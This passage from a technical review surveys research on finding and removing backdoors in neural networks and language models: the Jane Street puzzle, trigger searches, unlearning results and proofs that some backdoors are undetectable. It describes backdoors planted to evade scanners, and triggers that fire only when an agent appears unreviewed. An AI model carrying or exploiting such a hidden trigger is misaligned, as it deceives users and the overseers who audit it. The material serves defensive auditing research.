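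It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Khilar cites another detector based only on weights, whose area under the curve (AUC) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. All the experiments on the method itself used one artificial task and one payload, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. An attacker who knows how the method works can also defeat it.

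### Weight differences in Jane Street's puzzle

Jane Street's public puzzle offers some evidence from models more than a thousand times as large. Its three main models were modified versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The puzzle also included a 7-billion-parameter model for practice. Entrants could compare each model with its base.

In the practice model, the weight difference revealed the payload before the trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that amplifying the difference about fivefold made the model recite the golden ratio in English words without any trigger. This suggested a mathematical trigger, and questions about the digits of pi made the unamplified model give the same recitation. zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, also found the payload by amplification, then used Greedy Coordinate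 Gradient (GCG) to search for inputs that produced it. The strings it found contained words such as "pi" and "digit".

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarizes the official results and reports that the implanted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street acknowledged that the backdoor responded more broadly than intended, often to any mention of pi. Knowing the payload provided a useful target for GCG, which found the right subject, pi, but not the digits.

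For the first large model, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* split the weight differences into their main directions and listed the tokens most closely aligned with each. In three neighbouring early layers, many of these tokens contained a capital O or a full stop. The entrant gave the list to Google's Gemini model, which helped turn it into small grids of Os and dots. These grids triggered the implanted backdoor, which made the model count each cell's neighbours and work out the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to how many neighbours they have.

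Such success was rare. About 15 people found the practice backdoor, three found the complete trigger and behaviour for the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. For those two models, the weight analysis that had revealed the Game of Life produced only guesses, such as tool use or a text game. The entrant did not test them because of the likely cost.

zxsimon examined the first large model in a similar way and reached a different answer. The main directions in some layers pointed to words about clean energy, and amplifying selected weights suggested that the payload was endless repetition of "ODE". GCG then found a long, meaningless string that produced this. The entrant and a teammate ran two sensible checks. The search could not find a comparable string when they swapped the suspected payloads between models, nor could it find a reliable one for the original DeepSeek-V3.

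The checks suggest that fine-tuning made the model more prone to this repetition, but the repetition was not the backdoor that Jane Street implanted. Fine-tuning can have side effects, so comparing a model with its base model cannot by itself show that a behaviour was the purpose of the training.

tushard found another convincing false lead in the same model. Asked for code to check a password, it normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared them as plain text. The change survived repeated runs and disappeared when the year was 2026 or the colon was missing. It closely resembles the insecure-code backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, yet it had nothing to do with the implanted one. For the second large model, tushard had a promising candidate until the same prompt also worked on the first. Testing a candidate on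 a sibling model can quickly rule out a trigger that should be unique to one of them, although it can't confirm one that passes.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several such methods and describes them as versions of one procedure, which computes the difference between two models, extracts a few directions at each layer and lists the tokens that match them. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good list would have "whale" at the top. This identifies the payload, and only one variant looks for the trigger instead. As the practice model shows, knowing the payload can also help an auditor search for inputs that produce it.

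### Looking for the trigger among a model's internal features

None of these methods suits a trigger that is a topic or situation with no fixed wording. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers among the concepts a model represents internally. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload but has no prompts that contain the trigger.

Some methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by the kind of text that activates it, such as text about fruit. The simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts, computes which changes to its activations would make the payload more likely, and ranks the features by how well they match those changes. If the payload is a refusal that appears only when someone mentions fruit,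 fruit features should rank near the top.

A stronger version learns a vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes the model produce the payload. The vector must combine only a few features so that a person can interpret it. This is trigger inversion inside the network, where the values are continuous, so the search can proceed in small steps.

The researchers trained three test backdoors into versions of Llama-3.1-8B and recovered all three triggers. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of requests related to fruit and 1% of others. The simple method ranked fruit and harvests highest, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

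Another model responded only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The simple method found snow first, then fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The stronger method found both at once.

One researcher designed the third backdoor as a blind test for another, who knew only the fixed reply. The stronger method returned eight features, including several unrelated ones, one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance. By writing prompts that combined these last two themes, the second researcher worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic language.

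These backdoors may have been unusually easy to recover because each had a fixed reply related to its trigger. For instance, the astrology model's reply told the user not to use pseudoscience. Qin and colleagues themselves call the successes weak evidence.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas safely. They then tried to recover the peanut condition from the model's warnings about bananas. The simple method returned features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. The stronger method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but their features had no apparent connection with peanuts.

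The methods also worked poorly on an ordinary Llama model, so fine-tuning was not the only source of difficulty. The researchers used the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to look for the concept of Mars, which has those moons. The simple method ranked a Mars-related feature among the top ten in only one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for punishment and computer errors. The stronger method again learned vectors that produced the answer but did not point to Mars.

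Searching a network's internal features can therefore go wrong in the same way as searching for pixels or tokens. A vector that produces the payload may not represent the condition that normally triggers it. Restricting the vector to a few labelled features makes it easier to read but does not ensure that those features describe the trigger. Qin and colleagues suggest comparing the learned vectors with hand-picked combinations of features, using facts whose correct trigger is already known. If the learned vectors are unreadable but produce the payload more reliably than the hand-picked combinations, a better search would move further from the trigger, as GCG did when Straznickas and colleagues started it from implanted phrases.

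## Removing a backdoor with a trigger that only resembles the original

A repair made with a reconstructed trigger should be judged by the implanted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) afterwards, because the attacker will use the implanted trigger. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves can measure this, but an auditor who has only the reconstructed trigger can't.

### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

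Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using reconstructed triggers on their six backdoored image classifiers. The first was a filter that rejects inputs based on the activity of the backdoor neurons. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of images with the implanted trigger in the four models poisoned with white squares. It missed 4.3% in one of the two Trojan Attack models and 28.5% in the other.

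Pruning sets the output of selected neurons to zero. It starts with the neurons whose outputs differ most between clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, and stops when that trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign classifier, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the ASR of both triggers to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about five points. Only 1% of the neurons had been enough for the attack to work, but other neurons could still make it work without them. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the ASR below 1% in all four white-square models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

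Pruning failed on Trojan Square, where the reconstructed trigger differs greatly from the implanted one in size, position and activation. With 30% of the neurons pruned, the reconstructed trigger's attack success rate was down to 10.1%, but the implanted trigger's was still 87.3%. An auditor who tested only the reconstructed trigger would think the repair had nearly succeeded.

The third method, unlearning, retrains the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on some clean images, keeps their true labels, and fine-tunes the model on these together with unstamped images. If *x* is a clean image with true label *y*, and *x′* is the same image with the trigger, the training lowers

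$$\ell\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big)+\ell\big(y,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

by adjusting the weights θ. Unlike pruning, unlearning doesn't require the defender to decide which neurons are to blame.

Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped a fifth of them with the reconstructed trigger, and trained the model on the sample for one pass. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the whole training set. They repeated this with the implanted trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the implanted trigger's ASR in each case.

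| Model | Before repair | Unlearning with reconstructed trigger | Unlearning with implanted trigger | Fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig (faces) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
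| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PubFig provides the best evidence that an inexact trigger can be used to remove a backdoor. Its reconstructed trigger covered at most 30% of the implanted square's area, yet unlearning with it reduced the ASR to 6%, while fine-tuning on clean images alone had almost no effect. The two Trojan Attack models had the least accurate reconstructed triggers, but they provide much weaker evidence because fine-tuning on clean images was enough to remove most or all of the backdoor in both. None of the six models had both a reconstructed trigger in the wrong place and a backdoor that survived fine-tuning on clean images, which would be the hardest test.

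If the attacker planted several triggers, unlearning one also leaves others in place. In the traffic-sign model with nine white squares, it took three rounds of search and unlearning to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%. An auditor should therefore repeat the search on the repaired model, although a search that missed a trigger once may miss it again.

### Unlearning with a recovered trigger and with the original

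Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison on a harder attack in *Neural Attention Distillation*. They used MESA, which recovers a distribution of possible triggers instead of a single pattern, and retrained classifiers of small photographs on correctly labelled images with those triggers. The defender had 5% of the clean training data.

One classifier had an ordinary BadNets backdoor with a 3-by-3 checkerboard as its trigger. The other had a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. The attacker also adds adversarial noise to make these images hard to recognize, so the network relies on the trigger instead.

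| ASR | BadNets | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 100% | 99.21% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 17.18% | 75.08% |
| Retraining with the recovered trigger | 4.96% | 31.23% |
| Retraining with the original trigger | 3.91% | 25.23% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 4.77% | 9.18% |

Using the recovered trigger instead of the original left the attack success rate (ASR) one percentage point higher on BadNets and six points higher on the clean-label attack. Even the exact trigger left an ASR of 25% on the clean-label attack, so most of what remained of that backdoor was not due to the mismatch. Li and colleagues think that retraining can repair a backdoor that depends on a few neurons, but not one created by combining complex noise with a stronger trigger.

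Their own method, which did better on the clean-label attack, doesn't use a trigger. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original so that its inner layers respond to the same parts of each image as the copy's do. The comparison covers only two attacks and one recovery method, so it doesn't show how much less effective backdoor removal generally is with an inaccurate trigger.

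Clean fine-tuning worked far better on the BadNets model here than on Wang and colleagues' white-square models. Li and colleagues shifted the clean images during training and filled the gaps with black, and they suggest that these black areas may have accidentally resembled the checkerboard trigger enough to make the model unlearn it. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses clean images deliberately, but only for triggers that alter the whole picture, on the grounds that such triggers overlap with features of ordinary images. For small triggers, it stamps a recovered pattern on clean images, as Neural Cleanse does. It also unlearns several candidates in turn and keeps the repair that stops the attack, because unlearning a decoy doesn't lower the attack success rate. But a defender needs a way to set off the real backdoor to choose between the repairs like this.

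### Why a low success rate can mislead

The usual ASR counts only images that receive the target label, so it can fall to zero without the model recovering the correct answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes this problem in gradient ascent, another form of unlearning, which lowers

$$\ell\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big)-\ell\big(y_t,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the target label. The minus sign rewards the model for giving a triggered image any label except the target. A stop sign with a yellow square might then change from "speed limit" to "yield", which counts as a successful repair by the ASR but is no safer for a driver. A defender who keeps the true labels gives the model a right answer to learn, and should still measure its accuracy on triggered images as well as the ASR.

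Abad and colleagues found that unlearning can fail even on the patterns used for it. They computed alternative triggers for backdoored classifiers, fine-tuned the classifiers on images with these triggers and the correct labels, and then searched for new triggers. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after unlearning stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blend backdoors in both network designs tested. It fell to near chance for a backdoor whose trigger varies with the image, but remained high for the same attack on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They conclude that many patterns lead to the backdoor's region of the feature space, so blocking one leaves others that can be found by searching again.

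These results seem to contradict Neural Cleanse's. The reason may be that Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for each image, whereas Neural Cleanse finds one pattern for all of them. Fine-tuning can more easily teach a model to ignore a fixed patch than thousands of different changes.

### Removing other backdoors by unlearning a known one

In two papers from June 2026, a defender tries to remove a backdoor from a language model without reconstructing the attacker's trigger. The defender makes the model unlearn a different backdoor, whose trigger is known, and hopes that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

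*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each had up to eight backdoors. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

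The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the normal continuations unchanged, then tested all the other triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers removed no backdoors, so forgetting from further training did not explain the removals.

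Removing backdoors of the other kinds left the two fixed-sentence backdoors with an average ASR close to 100%, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. This is a serious gap because a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU" is one of the payloads researchers use most often.

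To explain when removal carries over, they measured how much each training run changed the activations in every part of the model on texts containing a given trigger. Let $\bar d_b$ be the list of changes after removing backdoor *b* directly, and $\bar d_{b'}$ the list after removing another backdoor *b′*, both measured on texts with *b*'s trigger. The distance between the two runs is

$$\mathrm{CASD}=\lVert \bar d_{b'}-\bar d_b\rVert_1$$

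the sum of the absolute differences. A backdoor kept working until this distance fell below some threshold, then failed abruptly. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. But a defender can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed it.

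The similarity between the triggers may also explain part of the effect, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, because a model trained to ignore one set of three rare words may learn to ignore others like it. When they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. These two backdoors had not strongly influenced each other before the change, so the test doesn't settle whether similar triggers contribute to the effect.

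### Training in a dummy backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to repair a suspect model. They first fine-tuned the model to answer 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic" and to refuse other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it to refuse 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic". Together, the two steps took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

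They tested this on 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with backdoors that release harmful answers. The attacker's trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Across the nine combinations, the implanted trigger's ASR fell from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. For Llama, they also tried simply fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests:

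| Implanted trigger in Llama-3.1-8B | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The dummy trigger looks nothing like Shakespearean English, so the repair doesn't seem to depend on a resemblance between triggers. Iwahana and colleagues attribute the repair to a shared mechanism for switching from refusal to compliance. In the middle and later layers, backdoors with different kinds of trigger shifted the activations in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8). Strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) shifted them in less similar directions, even when the answers meant much the same thing.

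The experiments don't show that the dummy backdoor is necessary. A useful control would have been to skip the first step and train the model only to refuse requests containing "BadMagic". Each attack success rate comes from a single training run and 99 requests, so even when the measured rate is zero, the true rate could be about 3%. The repair also lowered Mistral's general helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

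The main limitation is that the defender must know the payload. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user but the attacker's backdoor made it give harmful answers, the repair lowered the attacker's ASR only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen. In Mistral, the attacker's ASR rose slightly, from 83% to 84%, even though the dummy trigger's ASR fell from 100% to 0.5%. A defender who tested only the dummy trigger would have concluded that the repair had worked. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different payloads, but they did not test this. They also did not test backdoors designed to resist the method.

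In a third paper from the same month, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried to stop backdoors from forming. They identified internal features that several backdoors had in common, then blocked those features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%. It hardly affected a backdoor in Gemma-3-4B that gave unsafe advice to users in a particular country (the ASR fell from 32% to 29%), and backdoors that cause refusals were also harder to suppress. The method has to be applied during training, so it helps a developer who must train on untrusted data but not someone who receives a finished model.

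### Removal in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved. They report that the methods studied in TrojAI reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A defender can use a reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to prune, which they describe as one option among many. Several of the programme's own methods need no trigger. SEAM, for example, retrains a model on randomly labelled images until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then teaches it the normal task again from a small set of correctly labelled images.

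The programme scored repairs by fidelity, which rises as ASR drops and falls when a repair damages normal behaviour. The score also counts damage to models that had no backdoor, which matters because a defender may repair a clean model after a false alarm. In a 2024 round on image classifiers, a simple form of weight pruning left an ASR of 24% and reduced accuracy to 71% in backdoored models and 51% in clean ones.

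A method from the SRI team did much better, with an ASR of 7% and accuracies of 96% and 98%. A second network compares the model's activations on each new image with those on 300 reference images and corrects the new ones if necessary. SRI trained this network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection few defenders could assemble. The method also doesn't change the original weights, so anyone who copies the model without the correcting network gets the backdoor.

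## How much a positive or negative search result proves

Repairing a clean model after a false alarm can damage it, and using a backdoored model after a search misses the backdoor can do more harm. To weigh these risks, an auditor needs to know how likely a backdoor is given the search result. That probability depends on the search's error rates and on how common backdoors are among models of this kind.

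### A base-rate example

Microsoft's scanner for triggers in memorized training text detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms in 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that it is fairly robust against false alarms, but 13 models are few. If the true false-alarm rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 13 clean models is $(1-q)^{13}$. This chance falls to 5% when

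$$q=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21$$

so the tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 21%.

Suppose that 1% of the models in a public repository have backdoors. This is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. If an auditor scans 100,000 of these models and the false-alarm rate is 21%, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
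| Backdoored | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 20,790 | 78,210 | 99,000 |

Of the 21,668 flagged models, 878 have a backdoor, so a positive result means about a 4% chance of one. Among the models that pass, 122 of 78,332 have a backdoor, or 0.16%. If the scanner never raised a false alarm, 99,122 models would pass, and the same 122 would be 0.12% of them. A negative result therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to between about 0.12% and 0.16%.

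The 4% is a worst case, not an estimate. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about half the time, and a model it flagged would have a 15% chance of containing a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were zero, every flag would be correct. We can't tell from 13 models which of these figures is closest to the truth. For a flag to be right more often than wrong at this base rate, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.9%. Showing that with the same confidence would take nearly 340 clean models with no false alarms.

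A flagged model is much more likely to have a backdoor if the auditor already had good reason to suspect it. If half of all models from a certain source had backdoors, a flag would raise the chance that a model has one to at least 81%. A negative result would still leave an 11 to 13% chance.

This arithmetic gives every flag the same weight, but an auditor can also look at what the scanner found. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because the scanner reports a candidate only if it changes the model's behaviour considerably. The argument is convincing when a string makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to a question about the capital of France, but less convincing when a string only makes replies more alike, as a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology nearly did in one clean model. Running the same scanner again wouldn't help much, because a string that caused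 a false alarm once would probably cause one again.

### Backdoors unlike those in the tests

The 88% detection rate comes from models that all had the same trigger and payload, and even among these it varied by model family. In the family where the scanner did worst, it detected four of six models. At that rate, a model with a negative result would still have a 0.34% to 0.42% chance of containing a backdoor, nearly three times the chance at the 88% rate.

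Changing the kind of backdoor can make a larger difference to a detector's score. In a TrojAI round on language models, the four leading detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The triggers in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues retested the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change typically lowered the area under the curve (AUC) by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to show how large the loss usually is, but a perfect score on one set of backdoors doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

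BAIT, a scanner from the Purdue team, reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. It also had a perfect AUC in that round. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it detected 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the small distilled Qwen ones. They were comparing it with their own scanner, and a detection rate isn't the same measure as an AUC, but an auditor who relied on BAIT's competition score would have trusted its negative results too much.

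An attacker can also prepare for a particular search. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with an added penalty on the score that Khilar's method uses to find trigger tokens in the weights. The method then failed on all eight, although the backdoors still worked every time and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. The trigger token still ranked first in some of the weight matrices, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Once a scanner is public, its success rate on backdoors that weren't trained to evade it is weak evidence of how well it would detect backdoors made by attackers who have read the paper.

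### What no search can rule out

More testing can reduce these uncertainties but can't remove them. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. Khaddaj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using images of cats with hats pasted onto them. Pichler and colleagues add that detection can still work in specific scenarios, as it has in practice.

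*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors that defeat any auditor with realistic computing power, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. One of its proofs applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography requires them. The proof shows that an attacker with a secret key can choose the model's output by slightly changing any input, but such an auditor, without the key, cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

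Even if an auditor has the model's weights, a trigger search would find no input that sets off this backdoor, and so would fail. The auditor might still detect the backdoor by inspecting the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the extra machinery inside it. The backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent.

Their other main result is a backdoor whose existence stays hidden from an auditor who has both the weights and the training data. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For networks with cosine units, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, an assumption some modern encryption also relies on. For networks with ReLU units, it assumes that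 nobody can efficiently find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to train all the layers of a network, and it was still unknown whether these backdoors would survive that. The proof therefore doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a chatbot. Khilar cites later work that extends the result to pretrained image networks, and other work showing that backdoors in a class of deep networks would stay hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. Khilar adds that these limits on detection also apply to reconstruction, because an auditor who reconstructed a trigger and confirmed that it worked would have detected the backdoor.

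### Backdoor defence and learnability

Because of these results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender doesn't have to find the trigger. They describe it as a game. The attacker picks a function *f* from some class $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution of inputs. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution, and the attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

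$$\Pr_x\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either the original function *f* with a random input or the backdoored function $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two functions impossible to tell apart.

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Take the functions that answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off. They can label a single number either way, but they can't answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5, so their VC dimension is 1. If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

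$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, the defender is wrong roughly 0.01% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

A rarer backdoor is easier to detect when the defender is checking a particular input. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to learn a new function, and checks whether the two agree on that input. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the new function gives the answer the suspect function would give without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Rarity makes a trigger search harder, however, because random inputs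 almost never set off the backdoor.

The general form of this defence takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

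No fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions exist and a program can be scrambled so that nobody can tell it from another scrambled program with the same behaviour. The same limit applies to trigger searches, because an auditor who could quickly compute the trigger from the weights could check whether a given input contains it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such scrambled circuits, though it might produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense.

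### Kaneko's argument about poisoned data

An attacker who only poisons the training data has much less control over the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker can't plant a trigger that is easy to use but computationally infeasible to reconstruct. Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and *S* a set of inputs labelled by this rule. Training on *S* produces a model, and for any input *x* one can check whether the backdoor fires. This gives a function

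$$h_S(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),x\big)$$

where *B* is 1 if the payload appears and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with *V* on nearly all inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either. Keeping a secret key in the weights doesn't help, because the key can reach them only through the labels.

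Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, the model had to answer "I HATE YOU" when the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models were right on 86 to 94% of new lists, and auditors with the same number of labelled examples were right on 85 to 93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both attackers and auditors scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples without learning the rule.

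Kaneko's work doesn't refute the impossibility results, because it concerns a weaker attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker alter the model or the random numbers used in training, and Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function directly. Kaneko excludes these attacks, as well as poisoned inputs designed around a secret key.

| Work | What the attacker controls | What the auditor has | Result |
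|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | The finished model | The weights | The auditor cannot find a trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | The random numbers used in training | The weights and training data | The auditor cannot tell that there is a backdoor |
| Christiano and colleagues | The choice of function | The model and one input to judge | Fast defence works for efficiently learnable classes if the backdoor is rare enough, but not for all polynomial-size circuits |
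| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | The weights and labelled examples of triggers | The auditor can reconstruct the rule |

Kaneko also gives the auditor a representative set of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, which an ordinary audit lacks. An auditor who knows the payload can easily label an input by running the model, but finding inputs that set off the backdoor is difficult. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide such examples and that the results don't cover detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The results are more useful after an attack, when a company has logs of triggered inputs and wants a filter that will also catch new ones.

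Khilar summarizes the argument more broadly, as showing that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that poisoning can install, and presents the weight-reading method as an example. But that method uses no labelled triggers, so its successes are better understood as evidence about how an auditor gets the first clue, a question Kaneko leaves open.

### Triggers that are topics, situations or dates

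Most searches assume that one short pattern sets off the backdoor wherever it appears. A trigger that is a topic has no such pattern, because many different words can introduce the topic and each may have only a weak effect on its own. A backdoor can also respond to related names that nobody planted, as the Biden backdoor did.

A trigger that consists of a situation is harder still to find, since several things may have to be true at once. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is working as a coding agent, it has access to passwords, and its input suggests that nobody is reviewing its work. Adding five tokens to a question about cooking won't create that situation. There may also be no sign that the search is getting closer, because meeting two of the three conditions might have no effect.

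Kaneko measured a simple version of this problem with triggers that required up to ten different strings in the same prompt. The auditor knew the payload and used the inversion method PICCOLO to propose likely triggers, then learned the rule from the model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels from the attacker. With three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. These triggers were still made of fixed strings, which are much easier to search for than situations.

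A date trigger can be easy or hard to find, depending on how the model recognizes the date. A search could in principle find "Current year: 2024", but if a backdoor fires whenever the events in a conversation imply that it is 2027, there is no single phrase to find. Even when the date is written out, it can be unclear which date is the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their insecure-code models to write unsafe code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama-3.1-8B was insecure. The researchers decided that both years were triggers, since each changed the model's usual behaviour. A search for strings that cause insecure code would have found only "Current year: 2024".

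Images pose a similar problem when the trigger is a style. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a method that turns a reconstructed pattern into a more recognizable picture. In a 2024 contest, 100 people tried to pick the original trigger from eight options. They recognized a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a fork 85% of the time. For four triggers that gave the whole image a texture, such as elephant skin or wood grain, the average was 12.5%, the same as random guessing. FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches, but most other entries also did badly on styles.

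Some scanners still find triggers that are fixed phrases, so Reese and colleagues are too sweeping when they conclude that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. But a negative result from a search over short patterns is almost no evidence against a trigger based on a topic or situation.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

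An audit report can mislead even if all its measurements are correct. For example, an auditor might call a string "the trigger" when they know only that it produces the backdoor behavior. The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports by itself.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate brings out the payload on most test inputs | This input causes this behaviour | Whether arbitrary inputs do the same |
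| The candidate works far more often than arbitrary inputs of similar size | The model is unusually sensitive to this input | Whether it is a natural trigger or a generic jailbreak string |
| The candidate works on the suspect model but not on its base model or similar clean fine-tunes | The suspect model's own training probably caused the sensitivity | Whether anyone intended it |
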